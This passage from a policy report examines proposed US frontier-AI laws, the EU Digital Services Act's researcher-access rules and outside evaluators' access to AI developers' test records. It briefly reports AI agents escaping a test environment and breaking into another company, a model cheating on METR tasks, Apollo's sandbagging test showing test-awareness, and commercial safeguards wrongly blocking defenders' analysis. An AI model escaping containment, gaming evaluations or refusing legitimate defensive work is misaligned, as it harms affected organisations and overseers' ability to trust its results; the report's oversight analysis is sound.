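According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, tying the duties to large investments spares smaller companies unnecessary red tape. But a developer must meet both financial thresholds to move up a tier, so a company that had spent billions on a powerful model and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier. The government could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, which could become a problem if cheaper training methods let smaller models become dangerous.

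The bill borrows much of its wording from California's SB 53 but makes two important changes. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. The definition of catastrophic risk would also include helping people develop a cyber weapon, which SB 53 leaves out.

A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. The Hugging Face attack would very likely have qualified as a loss of control, but the bill does not define the phrase, so OpenAI might have argued that it never lost control because it could have switched the agents off. Adding a sentence to the bill that counts a model's escape from its test environment as a loss of control would settle this.

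An alarming test result is not an incident under the FRONTIER Act, so the two bills would treat the main cases differently:

| What happens | AI Incident Reporting Act, if the model is designated | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| A trial shows that an unreleased model helps novices make a virus | Report within 7 days | No prompt report from the developer |
| A model finds a practical attack on widely used encryption | Report within 7 days | No prompt report from the developer |
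| Agents escape from a test and break into another company | Report within 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or continuing | Report within 72 hours, if this counts as loss of control |
| Someone steals a model's weights | Report within 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or continuing | Report within 72 hours |

The bill would require large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another schedule that the department accepts. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes this duty more broadly, as covering catastrophic risk from a developer's models in general, "including internal use". The bill does create a confidential channel for reports on any catastrophic risk, but it requires only the summaries about internal use.

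Developers would also have to publish their risk assessments when they release a model. As in California, they could remove sensitive passages, but they would have to send the department the full version without being asked.

The July bill gives employees less help. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, is mostly right to complain that it gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. An employee, like any member of the public, could confidentially report a critical safety incident, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from dismissing an employee who did so.

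### Licensed evaluators and their access

The bill's most unusual feature is the independent verification organisation, a private body with a government licence to assess very large developers. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan explaining its tests and methods. Unlike the compliance auditors in Illinois, it would assess whether a developer's precautions are adequate.

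A developer would have to provide unredacted records, staff and systems on request, though it could set reasonable confidentiality rules. The organisation would have to disclose any significant limits on its access. At least every six months, it would send a report to the department and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 30 days to tell the department what it had done or planned to do in response.

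This arrangement gives the government another way to learn of an alarming test result. If the organisation concluded that a model's new capabilities had invalidated an earlier favourable assessment, it would have to report this within seven days. But the developer would have to provide information only when the organisation asked for it, and an evaluator who did not know about a test might never ask for the result. The bill would work better if it also required developers to report results that contradict the latest assessment without being asked.

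An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A longer suspension would need a written finding and could last 90 days at a time. Breaking such an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison.

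Under the bill, federal officials could not restrict a model on these grounds in any other way. ARI (2026) notes in its own plan for federal law that the Trump administration is already preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". The bill would require officials to explain in writing why they were stopping a model and to send Congress a copy of each order within three days. The bill might not have affected the NSA's reported request for a pause in cryptography research, because that was apparently only a request and may have been made on other grounds.

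### Who should choose the evaluators

Under the July text, each very large developer would choose its own verification organisation and presumably pay it. An organisation that wanted to keep its client would have a reason to be lenient. The government could counter this by withdrawing licences. It would have to withdraw an organisation's licence if a model the organisation had approved turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the organisation had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But the threat of a lawsuit would do little more to deter leniency, since the bill protects licensed organisations from almost all claims over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

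The standard the evaluators would apply is also vague. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest evaluators could easily disagree, because there is no agreed way to weigh benefits such as faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic. The result could therefore depend on which evaluator is assigned.

King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the July bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because licensed organisations can update their methods as models change, whereas a technical standard written into law would be hard to revise. That flexibility is an advantage because automated tests quickly become obsolete.

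However, the methods have to exist first. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that the duties listed in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law are really a sequence of steps, because evaluations and audits depend on methods that nobody has developed yet. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem. Organisations would propose methods when they apply for a licence, which might speed up the development of methods, but the department would need enough expertise to reject a weak proposal.

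ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government do the assessments itself at first. Private organisations could gradually take over as a healthy market developed, but they would need government approval, and the government would keep the power to act. CAISI would be the obvious place to start because it already tests models, but it would need many more people to assess every frontier developer continuously.

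Trahan responded to some of these concerns with an updated FRONTIER Act. She released a summary on November 19 and promised that the full text would follow, according to a notice from Targeted News Service. The update would guarantee evaluators' access, have the government assign evaluators to developers, and let officials order a company to correct problems.

Assigning evaluators is the most valuable of these changes because a company could no longer choose a lenient one. Some conflicts of interest would remain, since few organisations can do this work and many already depend on developers for contracts. A company might even be assigned its own former contractor. The bill should therefore specify who pays the evaluators, how long they stay with one company and when they may work for it afterwards. The NRC limits its resident inspectors to seven years at a plant for a similar reason.

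Corrective orders would fill another gap. In the July version, an evaluator could recommend changes and the developer had to respond, but the government had few ways to require those changes unless catastrophe was imminent. Officials with only an emergency power may hesitate to use it, especially against a company whose model millions of people rely on. An order to repair a particular safeguard would be easier to justify and to defend in court.

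### The SAFE AI Act and other proposals

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's update. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announced an outline rather than a bill. The differences between Moran's bill and the FRONTIER Act show that the exact trigger for reporting matters a great deal, so it is too early to tell how much the SAFE AI Act would require developers to disclose.

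ARI's August blueprint would have developers disclose every quarter how far they are automating AI research. Incident reports handle this subject badly because such automation tends to grow gradually, as models take over more of the coding and then more of the experiments. A developer subject to Moran's bill would have to decide when the automation had become serious enough to report, and could keep putting off that decision in good faith. A quarterly report would be due regardless, and officials could compare it with the previous one to see how fast automation was increasing. The blueprint is an advocacy group's proposal and has no formal status.

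A Senate draft would instead place a new federal duty of care on developers, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. This would give a company a reason to test its models, since a court might consider it careless to release one without testing. It might also discourage the company from writing down alarming results that a plaintiff could later use. The duty would not by itself require the company to tell anyone what it found, so the results would probably come out only through an investigation or a lawsuit.

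### The White House Accord

While Congress debated, AI companies reached a voluntary agreement with the Trump administration, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.

The White House announced deadlines on 3 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore start work a month before they have a common standard to apply.

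The Accord's advantage is that its auditors should be in place within three months of its signing. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the first licensed organisation might not begin its assessments until more than a year after the bill became law. But companies choose their own auditors under the Accord, as they would under the July bill, and those auditors hold no licence that could be revoked. A company could also abandon the commitment without breaking a reporting law. The Accord could still help Congress by revealing which records auditors need and which ones companies are reluctant to show them.

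### The dispute over state laws

The hardest question for the FRONTIER Act may be what happens to existing state laws, which federal law can override (known as preemption). The act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a larger draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. That draft would have blocked for three years any state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The block would have extended beyond safety laws to others, such as a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

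In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. The sponsors then narrowed the preemption. The July bill blocks state rules for developers on three subjects, all related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says this change answered the central concern of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, which now supports the bill. But the July bill also dropped the three-year limit, so the narrower preemption would be permanent.

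The bill's sponsors, including Scott Peters, a California Democrat, want one set of rules for the whole country instead of fifty different ones. The three existing state laws have different deadlines, recipients and audit rules, so a developer may have to report the same incident three times. State attorneys general would keep a role under the July text, which would let them receive the federal reports if they choose and sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million a day. California's current maximum is $1 million per violation.

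ARI mainly objects that the state laws would stop applying immediately, while the private market for assessing developers would take years to form. The bill's deadlines support this objection, since developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks and the department would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. In the meantime, California could not enforce its existing version of either duty. Congress could easily fix this by keeping each state duty in force until the federal one that replaces it begins.

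The preemption clause also covers more than the federal duties do. It would bar states from requiring developers to disclose the results of tests for catastrophic risk, or to report "other events" in training or testing that bear on a model's potential to cause catastrophic harm. Yet the July bill itself does not require developers to report an alarming test result promptly. If it passed unchanged, New York could not use its rulemaking power to add such a duty, and California's AB 1 would probably lose its requirements for risk assessments and state-assigned evaluators. The sponsors would have a much better case for overriding the states if they added Moran's seven-day duty to the FRONTIER Act.

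## The Digital Services Act: a legal right of access for vetted researchers

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 regulates online platforms and search engines. Article 40 gives outside researchers a legal right to data from the largest of them, including internal data. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the American state laws give independent academics a similar right to AI developers' data, so Article 40 is the closest existing model.

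The Act's strictest rules apply to services that the European Commission has designated and that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The companies that run them must assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public security, public health and children. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to *Digital Services Act*, a guide to the law (Peers, 2026).

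Article 40 gives researchers two rights of access to data. Under paragraph 12, in effect since 2023, they can ask the company directly for data that anyone can see on its site, such as public posts. Under paragraph 4, a public authority vets the researchers and then requires the company to give them access to internal data. This route opened in October 2025.

### What applicants must show

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a page from the Irish media regulator, summarises the tests for internal data. Each researcher must:

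- belong to a research organisation, such as a university;
- be independent from commercial interests;
- disclose who is funding the research;
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential, and protect personal data;
- show that the data and the time requested are necessary and proportionate;
- be studying systemic risks in the EU or the measures companies take against them;
- promise to publish the results free of charge.

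The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, explains how officials check these points. A signed declaration can be enough to show independence, and it need only cover interests relevant to the project. Applicants must say who is paying, how much and for how long, but the rules don't ban any type of funder. The security test takes more work because applicants must identify what could go wrong with the data and describe the technical, legal and organisational measures they will take. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, researchers outside the EU can also apply if they study risks within the EU.

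The delegated act's examples of data that researchers can request include what individual users saw, how a company moderates content, and the results of tests on new features before release. These test results are the closest thing in the Act to an AI developer's test records.

Each company must publish a catalogue of the data it holds, because researchers can't easily ask for records they have never heard of. The catalogue doesn't have to be complete, and researchers can request data it omits. In a September 2026 talk, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial, according to notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). An AI law would need a better catalogue, because outsiders know even less about a developer's internal tests than about a social network's data.

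### From application to access

Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Act. Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country, but the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base makes the decision. For most large platforms, that is Coimisiún na Meán in Ireland.

If the coordinator approves an application, it sends the company a "reasoned request", a legal demand that specifies the data, the deadline for providing access, and the means of access.

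The company can ask for changes on only two grounds: that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The coordinator then considers how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the conditions of access already prevent it. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations are a reason to change the means of access, but not an automatic reason to refuse it.

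A company that disagrees with the coordinator's decision can request mediation at its own expense, but the coordinator can decline to take part. If mediation fails, the decision stands. The company can also go to court at any point. Matheson, a law firm that advises companies on the process, notes that a company in Ireland may have to appeal under the country's broadcasting law, which sets tight time limits.

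| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The coordinator assesses the application and either sends a reasoned request or explains its refusal | 80 working days, or longer in justified cases |
| The company asks for changes and the coordinator decides | 30 days in total |
| The company requests mediation | 5 working days |
| The company and the coordinator choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
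| Mediation | Up to 40 working days |

The 30-day figure comes from *Time To Deliver* (Seiling, Ohme and colleagues, 2025). A company that used every step could delay access for nearly eight months after the application, even without an extension or a lawsuit. That may be tolerable for researchers studying how a social network affects elections, but for those studying an AI system, the developer could have replaced the model they applied to study by then.

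The coordinator also chooses how researchers will access the data. The company might send it to them, or they might have to use a secure processing environment, a computer system where they can analyse the data but not take it away. The company or a third party can run this system. Its operator must give each researcher a separate login, record who accessed which data, and provide enough computing power for the project. The company must also explain the data, for example by supplying codebooks, and generally can't restrict which standard analytical tools the researchers use.

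### The first year of requests

The coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media companies, and some concerned AI features. Weller said in her talk on 16 September that the coordinators had not yet approved any application. By then, the 80 working days had passed for all 49, so each had presumably been refused, been formally delayed, or become overdue for an answer.

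Earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. This is hard to reconcile with Weller's account, unless AlgorithmWatch had applied and was still waiting.

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their unsuccessful request for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their team, two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities, applied on the day the online portal opened. They wanted public posts that TikTok's own research tool didn't reliably provide, as well as internal data such as moderation guidelines. Ireland refused the request almost four months later, finding that it failed five of the seven tests.

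Some of the reasons were technicalities. The Irish authority did not accept the team's proof that its members worked at universities because the documents were not in one of the authority's official languages. More substantively, the team had not sufficiently justified the data and the period it wanted, or shown that it could keep the data secure. Goanta and Iamnitchi had used the security standards that satisfied their research funders. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, security officers and data protection staff from the start.

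That advice favours rich universities, and a researcher comparing several platforms must apply separately for each. But strict vetting is easier to defend for dangerous-capability research than for social media posts. A careless researcher could do much more harm with a transcript of weapons advice than with a list of moderation decisions.

The companies have apparently not caused any of the delay so far. When Matheson wrote, some time after February 2026, the Irish regulator had not yet sent any company a reasoned request, so nobody can say yet how often companies will object on grounds of security or trade secrets, or how readily coordinators will accept their objections.

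### The decision against X

The older right to public data shows what can happen when a company decides who gets access. In December 2025, the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for breaking the Digital Services Act, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) sets out the Commission's findings. For five months after the duty began, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024, it approved 4.7% of applications. X told the Commission that three employees handled requests part-time. It would also ask an applicant for more information on one point and then reject the application on another.

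X had turned away researchers based outside the EU and steered rejected applicants towards a service costing at least $5,000 a month. X's terms also prohibited scraping, the automatic collection of public pages. The Commission ruled that X must provide free access and could not forbid qualified researchers to scrape. It also rejected X's definition of research on systemic risks as too narrow. A study may cover elections around the world, for example, if this helps explain the risks to elections in the EU.

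According to Bruns, X has rejected about three quarters of researchers' applications, while TikTok has approved about three quarters, though these figures partly rely on researchers' own reports. The quality of the applications may explain some of the difference, but a right that depends this much on which company receives the request is not very secure. The vetted route avoids this problem by giving the decision to a regulator, but researchers have to wait a long time for it.

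X, its parent company X.AI Holdings and its owner Elon Musk each challenged the fine in court on 16 February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. In *Case T-120/26* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, X.AI Holdings argues that the Commission read duties into Article 40(12) that the text doesn't contain. In July the Commission accepted X's compliance plan, which covers researchers' access to data. The fine came more than two years after the duty took effect. If a company refuses researchers access, they may have no quicker remedy, because the EU's courts have not settled whether private parties can sue under the Act.

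The case also exposed a weakness in how the EU protects secrets. The marking on the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) restricted it to people who needed to know its contents and required them to store it encrypted. In January 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives published an inconsistently redacted copy on X, which Republicans on the committee said they had obtained by subpoena. This did little harm, since the Commission has to publish a version anyway. But if a European regulator described a dangerous test result in a decision about an American AI developer, Congress could demand that document too.

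### The American proposal

The closest American equivalent is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that Senator Chris Coons and colleagues from both parties introduced in 2022 and again in 2023. Congress has not passed it. Under the bill, the National Science Foundation would judge proposals from university and non-profit researchers. Social media companies would have to supply the data for approved projects, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce this requirement.

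Having scientists review the proposals is a strength, because a media regulator may know little about research methods. For AI tests, the reviewers would also need to judge security risks, which the National Science Foundation could not easily do alone. The bill would protect researchers and journalists from lawsuits for collecting public data responsibly. But it covers social media platforms, not AI developers' internal tests.

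### Whether the Act covers AI chatbots

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (Stanciuc 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By mid-October the Commission had designated no other chatbot, though Article 40 also covers AI features inside designated services, such as the summaries in Google's search results.

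The designation is based on ChatGPT's web search, which 159.1 million people in the EU use. Many conversations with ChatGPT involve no search, and it is unclear whether the Act's strictest duties apply to them. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service. They also see a case that the duties do cover these conversations, because OpenAI must assess risks from its search service and "related systems", which might include the chat function.

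### A request for uplift-study records

Suppose a developer announces that its new model gives novices little help in growing a virus. A university team doubts this and asks for the records of the uplift study behind it: the protocol, the participants' chat logs and search histories, and their grades. If a law like Article 40 covered AI developers, most of its tests would still make sense:

| Test | Would it work for this request? |
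|---|---|
| Affiliation | Yes, unchanged |
| Independence | Yes, though the declaration should cover recent work for any AI developer |
| Funding | Yes, if applicants also list free computing power and special access to models |
| Necessity and proportionality | Yes, unchanged |
| Purpose | Yes, after rewording to cover risks from a model as well as from an online service |
| Data security | Only for the less sensitive records |
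| Free publication | Only after someone has checked the results for dangerous details |

The necessity test would be particularly useful because it would make the team split its request. To check the statistics, the team would need the protocol and the anonymised grades, which it could analyse in an ordinary secure environment. It would need the chat logs only if it suspected that the graders had misjudged the participants' work. If the study used harmless substitutes for dangerous organisms, the logs could go into the same environment once someone had removed personal details.

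Logs that contain workable advice on a weapon need stricter treatment. The team might have to read them at the developer's offices or a government site, on a computer with no internet connection. Illinois lets AI developers forbid auditors from taking notes, but researchers regrading hundreds of answers need to take them. They could leave their notes on site and take away only the new grades.

Some members of the team would probably need security clearance as well. The delegated act doesn't mention clearance, and it recognises risks to the EU's security only as a reason for a coordinator to take longer over an application. Governments mostly give clearances to their own citizens, so requiring clearance would exclude many of the foreign researchers Article 40 now admits. A sensible rule would require clearance only for the most dangerous logs and let members without it work on everything else.

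The promise to publish would need an exception. The team could publish its conclusion and the number of grades it would change, and give the regulator the full version. The regulator should decide what to remove, because a developer could otherwise remove criticism and cite safety as the reason.

Under the existing article, the request would most likely fail. If the developer were Anthropic, the coordinator would have to refuse at once, because the Commission has not designated Claude. OpenAI would be a harder case once its new duties begin. The main obstacle would be that the risk has to come from the designated service or from how people use it, and an uplift study with the safeguards switched off measures the model rather than the service. The topic would be less of an obstacle, since public security and public health are both on the Act's list of systemic risks.

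The team's best argument would be that the study tested a new feature before its release, which is one of the examples listed in the delegated act. This might work for a model that OpenAI was about to put into ChatGPT's search function, but it would not work for a research model it never meant to release, like the one chiefly involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could also dispute whether chat logs are data. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, finds that neither the Digital Services Act nor the delegated act defines "data", and that platform companies tend to limit it to anonymised, numerical datasets prepared in advance.

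The team would do better to ask how ChatGPT's search function answers real users' questions about dangerous viruses. That request concerns the designated service itself, so a coordinator could approve it. The answer would show what the safeguards let through, but not what the model could do without them.

To cover the original request, the EU would have to attach the right of access to the model instead of the service. It could add this right to the AI Act, which already identifies the models that pose systemic risk, and let the AI Office vet the researchers. The amendment would have to include models still in testing and shorten the 80 working days to a few weeks. The Office's small safety team would struggle to meet that deadline unless the Office hired more staff or limited the number of applications.

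## Outside evaluators of AI models: contracts, safe harbours and levels of access

Academics have no legal right to an AI developer's test records, so they have to ask for them. Developers let some outsiders examine their models, but they choose the outsiders and set the terms. Researchers who test a model without an invitation can lose their accounts and may break the law.

### What each level of access can show

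Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish access to a model from information about it and from the time allowed to study it. A developer can be generous with one and stingy with another. The table combines the first two, roughly from least access to most:

| What the outsider gets | What the outsider can establish | What could leak |
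|---|---|---|
| The public model | What ordinary customers can get from it | Little that customers could not find themselves |
| A version with fewer safeguards | Roughly what the model can do when it does not refuse | Dangerous answers |
| Reasoning records and logs | Whether the model cheated, refused or suspected a test | Dangerous details in the transcripts |
| Fine-tuning, meaning further training on the outsider's own data | A better estimate of the most the model could do | The data and methods that drew out the ability |
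| Internal reports and staff interviews | Whether the company's tests were sound and its precautions work in practice | Trade secrets, hazardous results and weaknesses in safeguards |
| The weights (the numbers that make up the model) or a full view of its internal workings | Hidden abilities that questioning the model can miss | In the worst case, the model itself |

Reviewing the logs of a test can change its result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test by METR, the non-profit that also examined the Hugging Face attack. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. GPT-5.4 seemed to manage tasks of about 13 hours, but people who reviewed the runs found that it had sometimes cheated. Excluding the successes it achieved by cheating lowered the estimate to about six hours.

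Reasoning records can also show that a reassuring score is less reliable than it looks. Apollo Research, another evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its behaviour. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed these signs and trusted the result too much.

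Developers often give outside evaluators only limited internal information. In one evaluation, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results. Such a statement is of some use, but an evaluator needs the results themselves to check it.

Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had tried to fully inspect a closed model's internal workings. An evaluator could do this without a copy of the weights, by working through an interface on the developer's servers or at its offices. Handing over a copy would add a serious risk of theft and reveal little more.

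Outside evaluators need enough time and computing power as well as access. They had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most risks. When Britain's AI Security Institute gave models ten times the computing budget in a hacking test, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. An evaluator with a week and a small computing budget could easily underestimate a model's capabilities.

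### Government testers

Two government testing bodies, CAISI in the US and the AI Security Institute in Britain, test models by agreement with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have let both bodies study several versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, and have told them about known weaknesses, which is more access than most private evaluators get.

The American body is poorly placed to use this access. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the body has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director. It has stopped publishing its reports on models, and the government recently asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

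In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September. The public therefore could not see what the developers had agreed to, and CAISI was no longer sharing its findings with anyone.

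Politics can also interrupt voluntary access. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the British institute new models before release. It dropped that request in October, according to a Telegraph report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

### What the contracts say

Private evaluators usually work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). That makes OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) useful, because it includes excerpts from several agreements. Their main terms are:

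- Assessors can publish non-commercial research, but OpenAI must first approve it in writing. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual accuracy.
- Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work and the terms of the contract. In one agreement the secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets.
- OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the result. Some assessors decline.

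The approval clause is the most troubling. Under it, an evaluator who found that an unreleased model could help people make a virus would need OpenAI's permission to warn anyone. But one of the agreements allows disclosures that the law requires. If a statute required evaluators to report such findings to a regulator, an evaluator under that agreement could comply without breaching it. The exception might not cover reports that a statute only invited evaluators to make.

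METR obtained better terms for a risk report in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read non-public evidence. According to METR, the companies could decide which of that evidence was made public but had no editorial control over the report. METR is funded by donations, although developers give it free use of their models.

Evaluators have recently begun working inside the companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving this access and would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

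On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give less access than Altman promised.

The case for embedding evaluators is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do this work and so has an interest in the argument, but the warning signs of May and June support it.

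What evaluators can learn depends heavily on how freely they can work once they have access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests precautions such as company-managed devices, limited sessions and escorts, but warns that overly strict terms could stop evaluators from following up something unexpected. In the Hugging Face review, OpenAI limited the dates that outsiders could examine, which had much the same effect.

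### Trusted access and bug bounties

Trusted-access programmes let approved professionals use abilities that a developer blocks for ordinary customers. Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends letting verified organisations use a model to find software flaws before other users can. Developers have also asked biologists to try models without safeguards. OpenAI had a panel of experts try GPT-5 this way and judge how much it would help a novice.

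Defenders sometimes need such access urgently. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on commercial models blocked the analysis because they misclassified it as an attack. The company's staff had to run a model with publicly available weights on their own computers instead. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, a post by disclose.io, which campaigns for security researchers, describes this incident and asks developers to publish their criteria for vetting researchers. Researchers who work alone may otherwise have no way to qualify.

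Trusted access helps people use a model, but it does not entitle them to the developer's own findings. A biologist with access to an unrestricted model could run new experiments on it and still not know what the company's uplift trial found. Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, usually give even less access, because participants mostly test products they can already use.

### Why developers want to choose their partners

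Developers have good reasons to be selective. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model or study its filters learns things that would help an attacker, and may carry trade secrets from one company to another. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive to a few staff, but a university department might struggle to do the same.

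Supervising outsiders takes staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release. Some tests need equipment that few outsiders have. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as it could, to learn what an attacker might achieve. It asked outsiders to review the method rather than repeat the work, and changed the final process after their comments.

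These are good reasons to vet evaluators, but the developer need not do the vetting. The EU already has public authorities vet researchers who want social media data. A developer that picks its own evaluators can also drop them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

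Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR's work could not be a meaningful check. Although METR depends on the AI companies, it has published unwelcome findings, including weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. But readers cannot tell whether it has softened a conclusion or avoided a question to keep its access, and a less established evaluator with one big client would be under more pressure.

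Research on evaluators' independence mostly supports this worry, though more of the evidence concerns incentives than biased results. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that most evaluators get no more access than ordinary users, and that those with more depend on the companies' goodwill. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, add that the few qualified evaluators move in the same circles as developers' staff and tend to think about risk the same way. Assigning evaluators to companies, as the updated FRONTIER Act would, does not solve that problem.

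Kalkar and colleagues propose paying evaluators from a common fund, so that none depends on a particular client. If a company objected to a request for information, it would have to suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. An evaluator could also conclude that it had too little evidence to judge. This last idea is particularly good because a company could no longer get a favourable report by withholding records that reflect badly on it.

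### The legal risks of testing without an invitation

Anyone with an account can test a public model, but the contract may forbid the most useful tests. OpenAI's services agreement prohibits customers from bypassing its protective measures or safety mitigations. A researcher who tests those measures could therefore break the agreement and lose the account needed to finish the study.

The main American computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access computers without authorisation. Customers have permission to use the service, so breaking its terms might not violate the Act, but few academics want to test this in court. The Justice Department tells prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security research, but researchers cannot enforce this policy in court. The policy also may not protect someone who tests whether a model gives weapons advice, because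 giving such advice is not a security flaw in the usual sense.

Copyright law adds another risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, which can include software. An exemption covers good-faith security research, but it offers no defence under other laws and comes up for renewal every three years. The latest review was under way in the autumn of 2026.

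A developer can promise not to sue outside researchers or close their accounts, but it cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or the laws on biological weapons.

### Safe harbours and flaw reports

In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) proposed that Congress create one by extending the protections in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a social media bill that never passed, to research on AI models. It also proposed a Defense Department bug bounty for AI models to reward people who find unsafe behaviour as well as security flaws.

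Some companies were sympathetic, but several told Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their policies until the government made them. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice have since made a promise of this kind, but it covers only evaluators the companies select themselves.

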